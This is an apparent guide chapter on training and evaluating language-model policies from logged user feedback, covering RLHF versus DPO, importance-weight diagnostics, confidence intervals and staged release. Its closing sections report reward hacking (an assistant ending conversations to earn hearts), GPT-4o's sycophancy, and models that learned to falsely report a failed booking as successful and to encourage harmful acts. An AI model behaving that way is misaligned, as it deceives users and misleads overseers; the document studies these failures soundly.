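*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) compares RLHF and DPO mathematically in a simplified setting. It assumes that the reward and the logarithm of the policy's probability are both weighted sums of features, except that the latter also has a term that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The result depends on the number of preferences, the strength of the KL penalty, and the number of parameters in the reward model and the policy.

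Estimating more parameters generally takes more data. If approval depends on 10 features but the policy has 1,000 parameters, learning the reward is a much smaller problem than learning the policy directly from ratings. The developer can then generate as many new responses as needed to train the policy, which takes computing time but no more ratings. This advantage disappears if the reward is as complicated as the policy.

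It also depends on the reward model having the right form. If no weighted sum of the features matches people's real preferences, RLHF in this setting has an additional error that more data cannot remove. DPO's shortfall still shrinks towards zero with more data, provided the developer adjusts the KL penalty's strength. This is compatible with the overoptimisation that Rafailov and colleagues found, because there too DPO did well at some penalty strengths and badly at others.

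Ackermann and colleagues trained language models on datasets of 25,000 to 200,000 pairs. DPO and WPO did better than the methods with a reward model when there were few pairs, and worse when there were many. In theory, DPO should gain the advantage as the dataset grows, because a permanent error in the reward model matters most when there is plenty of data. The results may differ from the theory because PPO trains on new responses, or because the researchers didn't adjust DPO's penalty for each dataset.

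A weighted estimator makes no assumption about the form of people's preferences, but for most long responses it needs too many ratings to be practical.

### Decision table

The thresholds here are rough, because they come from simple examples and small experiments.

| Situation | Approach | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The policy chooses among a few prompts, tools or response types, and the log has propensities | Doubly robust estimator, or self-normalised IPS without a good reward model | Options that the log seldom contains |
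| Responses of about 20 tokens, similar old and new models, and thousands of ratings | Doubly robust estimator | An average weight well below 1 |
| Long responses, single ratings and little computing power | KTO, with early stopping | Biased or mistaken ratings |
| Long responses, paired comparisons and little computing power | DPO, possibly with importance weights, and early stopping | Probability moving to unlogged responses |
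| Long responses, many comparisons and enough computing power to generate new text | Reward model, retrained as the policy changes | A rising score without better responses |
| Long responses and a budget for some new ratings | Reward model, with new ratings for its highest-scoring responses | Too few ratings per response |
| Deterministic logging or no usable propensities | Reward model, with the policy kept close to the old system | Predictions for responses unlike the log |
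| Long responses and fewer than about 2,000 comparisons | Collect more feedback, or choose among a few prompts | A reward model little better than chance |

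## Checking the trained policy before release

After training a policy to maximise an estimate, a developer should never report that estimate as the policy's value. On the A/B/C log, that would mean reporting 100% approval for a policy that only 30% of users would approve of. It makes sense to start with the checks that reuse the log, which take the least effort, and end with those that put the new policy in front of users, which take the most.

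### Splitting the log

Before training, the developer can split the log into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop, and a test set for the final estimate. Lefortier and colleagues did this with 21 million single-product Criteo banners. The table shows the estimated clicks per 10,000 banners on the test set, with 99% confidence intervals.

| Policy | IPS estimate |
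|---|---|
| Logging policy | 53.5 ± 0.2 |
| Trained with a reward model | 48.4 ± 3.3 |
| Trained on IPS | 54.1 ± 2.5 |
| Trained on the doubly robust estimate | 57.4 ± 14.0 |
| POEM | 58.0 ± 3.4 |

Only POEM's interval lies entirely above the logging policy's. The doubly robust policy has almost the same estimate as POEM, but its interval runs from 43 to 71, so it could easily be worse than the logging policy. Its average weight was 1.005, which looks normal.

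When splitting a chat log into the three sets, the developer should keep all of a user's conversations in one set, along with near-identical prompts from other users. If records were assigned at random and a user had asked the same question three times, two copies could land in the training set and one in the test set. A policy that had memorised the training copies would then seem to generalise.

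The evaluation also needs its own reward model, fitted on records that training didn't use. If the policy learned to choose C because of a wrong prediction of 0.9, as in the earlier example, the same reward model will give 0.90 again on any test set that lacks C. The Lin study is open to a similar objection, because its metric was also one of its training objectives. At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained against a model that scores each response separately, and for evaluation they added a second model that compares two responses directly. Both models learned from the same preference data, though, so they may share some mistakes.

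It also helps to use more than one estimator. Lefortier and colleagues recommend reporting IPS and self-normalised IPS together, with a standard error. A large gap between them, like the earlier estimates of 0.31 and 0.59 for a policy that mixed A and C, means the log lacks responses the policy often gives. Agreement is less informative, because both estimators use the same propensities and will be wrong if the propensities are wrong.

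### Reading the diagnostics

The next table shows what the developer could calculate from the 20 ratings without knowing any true approval rates.

| Policy | Average weight | Effective sample size | Largest share of weight in one record | Estimate, clipped at 5 | Clipped at 10 | Unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 16 | 6% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Always B | 1 | 3 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
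| Always C | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three policies pass the average-weight test and meet the earlier rule that the effective sample size should be at least 1% of the log. The clipped estimates are more revealing, because C's estimate doubles whenever the clipping limit doubles, so it depends mostly on a number the developer picked. But the diagnostics can't show that C is a bad response. B also looks doubtful, even though it is the best of the three, because the log contains little evidence about either B or C.

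The 1% rule works better with large logs and simple problems. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* combines it with self-normalised IPS and a significance test on separate data. In a test on 2,000 synthetic policies close to the logging policy, this procedure approved none of the 694 that were worse than the logging policy and missed 10 of the 1,306 that were better. Among policies close to the best possible one, it approved 6 of the 368 that were worse than the logging policy. Each action was a single number from a known distribution, which is a far easier case than text.

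The rule also catches extreme cases. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a study of language models that choose sepsis treatments, includes a comparison policy that picks treatments at random. The random policy's effective sample size was 1 out of 500 patients, or 0.2%.

A developer can choose a more useful threshold by deciding how precise the estimate has to be. If about 60% of users approve, the typical error of a self-normalised estimate is roughly $\sqrt{0.24/n_{\text{eff}}}$, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. Reducing the typical error to 2 percentage points therefore requires an effective sample size of about 600, regardless of how many ratings the log contains.

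The diagnostics are only a rough guide to the error of an off-policy estimate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compared them with the actual error of inverse propensity scoring (IPS) in 540 test settings where a policy selects a fixed number of candidates. The correlation with the error was −0.41 for effective sample size, 0.35 for the largest weight and 0.42 for a measure of missing overlap. With correlations of this size, the diagnostics can help separate safer estimates from riskier ones, but they can't show that any single estimate is accurate.

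Clipping and smoothing can also raise the effective sample size without adding any information. If the developer replaced every weight with 1, the effective sample size would equal the number of entries in the log, but every policy would get the same estimate. The developer should calculate the effective sample size from the original weights.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* shows that the effective sample size can be misleading after the weights are stabilised. The paper compared five systems' answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with Llama 3.3 70B as the logging policy and GPT-5's quality scores in place of human feedback. For the three systems that differed most from the logging policy in model, instructions or intended quality, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. Stabilising the weights raised it above 80%, but IPS then ranked only 47% of pairs of systems correctly, compared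 with the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the problem was that the propensities were inaccurate. One target used the same model and instructions as the logging policy, so its effective sample size should have been close to 100%, but it was 26%.

The developer also needs to know how much probability the new policy gives to responses outside the log. A language model gives nearly all its probability to such responses, so *Causal Judge Evaluation* instead checks whether the log contains responses typical of the new policy. The method finds the average log-probability per token that 90% of the new policy's own responses reach, then calculates the share of logged responses that also reach it. This share was 80% for the model identical to the one that produced the log and 19% to 49% for the others. The researchers advise against relying on the log alone when the share is below 70%, a threshold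 they chose for a log of about 5,000 prompts and differences of about 2 percentage points.

Diagnostics that use weights are reliable only if the propensities are accurate. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, very few weights reached the clipping limit, but the estimated probabilities for tool use differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average.

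### Confidence intervals

The method for computing a 95% confidence interval should, over many logs, produce a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. The usual range is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works when the estimate averages many contributions and no single one dominates.

For the policy that always gives C, the 95% interval would contain the true value of 0.30 only about a quarter of the time. Of logs with 20 ratings, 74% contain no approval of C. In those logs, the estimate and its standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. In the other logs, the interval is so wide that it almost always includes 0.30.

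Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the records many times, have the same problem if the log contains no approvals of C. They can also omit some of the uncertainty. The sepsis study warns that its intervals treat the fitted models as fixed, so they leave out how much retraining those models would change the results.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimate causes a further error, even when each policy's interval is correct on its own. In the earlier example of 1,000 policies that all had a true value of 0.60, the highest estimate was about 0.76. Its 95% interval would run from 0.66 to 0.86, which excludes the true value. This policy was chosen because its error was large and positive, and the interval does not correct for that selection.

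The developer can fix this by choosing the policy on the validation set and then evaluating only that policy on the test set, where its new estimate would average 0.60. If the developer wants to compare 20 finalists on the test set, widening each interval from 1.96 to about 3 standard errors on either side of the estimate keeps the chance that any interval misses the true value below 5%, provided the standard errors are reliable. If the developer returns to training after a disappointing test result, the test set becomes another validation set.

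It also helps to leave poorly covered policies out of the comparison. In Schweisthal and colleagues' tests of best-of-N sampling, the effective sample size was 3,973 when the model wrote one response, about 25 when it wrote 256, and 10 when it wrote 512. They also tried a selection rule meant to accept only safe improvements. When the rule used the doubly robust estimate, raising the maximum number of responses from 256 to 512 increased their measure of harm from 0.12 to 0.24 for a Llama model and from 0.14 to 0.33 for a Qwen model. When it used importance weighting alone, the harm stayed close to zero.

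### When to stop training

Exploitation often shows up as a gap between numbers that should move together. The training estimate keeps rising while the validation estimate levels off or falls. The average weight on the validation set drifts away from 1, or the estimate starts to depend heavily on the clipping limit. The responses themselves may get longer or begin to repeat a phrase. A developer who trains with importance weights could use a rule like this:

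1. Every few hundred steps, save the policy and calculate the estimate, average weight and effective sample size on the validation set.
2. Stop if the effective sample size falls below the number needed for the desired precision, if the average weight leaves the range from 0.9 to 1.1, or if the estimate hasn't improved for three checks in a row.
3. Discard the saved policies that fail the first two limits. Among the rest, keep the one with the highest lower confidence bound.
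4. Collect new ratings for that policy and for an earlier one, and go back to the earlier one if the later one isn't better.

The developer must use judgement to set the exact limits, and should write them down before training, because they may be tempted to excuse a warning when the estimate looks good. If the policy was trained against a reward model and its responses are long, the importance weights are not useful to monitor, so the decision to stop depends almost entirely on the new ratings in step 4.

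### Rating the new policy's own responses

Fifty new ratings of C would give the developer enough evidence to reject the new policy, which another log of 20 would not. About 15 of the 50 would be approvals, giving an estimate of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.065 and a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.43. The whole interval is below the old policy's value of 0.60. The developer doesn't need propensities, weights or overlap for this estimate because the new policy wrote the responses being rated.

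Fifty ratings can reveal a severe failure but not a modest improvement. The developer would need about 1,500 ratings of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 60% to 65%. The raters should see the old and new responses in random order without knowing which is which. They also need clear instructions, since the eBay stars show that ratings collected without explanation can be of little use.

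An automatic judge can reduce the number of ratings needed to compare policies. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, each policy wrote new responses to all the prompts, and a cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored them. The researchers used GPT-5's ratings of a sample of the logging policy's responses to learn how to convert these scores into estimates of GPT-5's ratings. The adjusted scores put 94% of pairs of policies in the right order. Adding importance-weighted data from the log didn't improve the ranking.

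The unadjusted scores ranked 91% of pairs correctly but estimated the actual level of quality poorly. Their 95% intervals contained the true value in none of 50 runs. Adjusted scores can also fail for a new kind of response. They overrated a deliberately unhelpful system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore recommend collecting 50 to 200 trusted ratings of each new policy to check the judge. In their tests, another language model supplied the trusted ratings, so a developer who cares about users' opinions would have to repeat the check with people.

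### Releasing the policy in stages

Hired raters may have different preferences from users, so the next check is a live comparison. The developer can let staff and volunteers try the new policy, then give it to a small random share of users while the rest keep the old one. Randomising by user is better than randomising by message, because someone who gets both policies in one conversation can't rate them separately. Both policies also need to run at the same time, since the questions users ask may change from month to month.

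Nie and colleagues tested their first seven models internally, then compared each of the eight later models with a baseline in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight increased both the breadth of users' engagement, by up to 8.8%, and its depth, by up to 19.4%. The other didn't, although it had been through the same offline evaluation. Fixing the length of the test in advance is important because a developer who checks the results every day and stops as soon as they are significant will find false improvements more than 5% of the time.

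When feedback is rare, a test needs a very large sample to detect a change in it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant to earn heart reactions, which users give to about 0.1% of its messages. They randomly assigned users to a baseline, a moderate version or an aggressive version, with at least a million prompts for each. The moderate version raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. This calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many prompts and some users give hearts more freely than others. If accounting for this made the standard error 10% larger, the interval would include zero. The aggressive version's 28% gain is much less likely to be due to chance.

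Once a randomised test has started, the old log can make the comparison more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis tried six families of estimators that combine a small experiment with a large log, on summarisation and coding tasks. No family was best in every case, and the results depended on the size of the experiment and on how closely patterns in the log matched the outcome of interest. If the service stores propensities during the test, the developer also gets a better log for the next round of training.

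### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

A live test can confirm that users give the new policy more positive feedback, but not that they do so because it is useful. The aggressive version of Meta's assistant got 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and the model learned to end conversations. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, it asked about half as many follow-up questions, and it answered one user's gibberish with repeated goodbyes.

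A better estimate wouldn't have prevented this. Across ten earlier models, the rate of hearts predicted by Han and colleagues' reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate, and the aggressive version did get more hearts.

The same kind of failure reached far more people in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in reinforcement learning. Its early assessment was that several changes, including this one, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not describe using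 an off-policy estimator, so the case is evidence about the feedback rather than the estimators.

The update had passed most of the checks a careful developer would make. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. It had no specific test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

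Accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by the New York Times, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The version had won the A/B tests because users came back more often. According to The Star's reprint of the investigation, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), one of the first signs of trouble came in March, when OpenAI's leaders received emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, so restoring the previous version may not have removed the whole problem.

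OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers.

Experiments suggest that training for approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO over several rounds. In most settings, they also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to simulate the users' ratings. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user and the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage drug use or violence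 in users who wanted approval for that behaviour.

The model learned to give such encouragement even when only 2% of users rewarded it, and it behaved well with nearly everyone else. A random sample of 50 users would include nobody from that 2% about 36% of the time. A larger sample wouldn't help a developer who looked only at ratings, because the users whom the model harmed liked its answers. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found the trained models no worse than before.

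These results show that manipulation can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. The researchers chose settings where they expected it, and the background information about vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or dependent, which made them easier for the model to identify. Still, the experiments are a good reason to have independent reviewers read conversations from different groups of users, including highly rated conversations, and compare the assistant's claims with the record of what its tools did. Automating this review is risky. When Williams and colleagues used language models to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, it helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.
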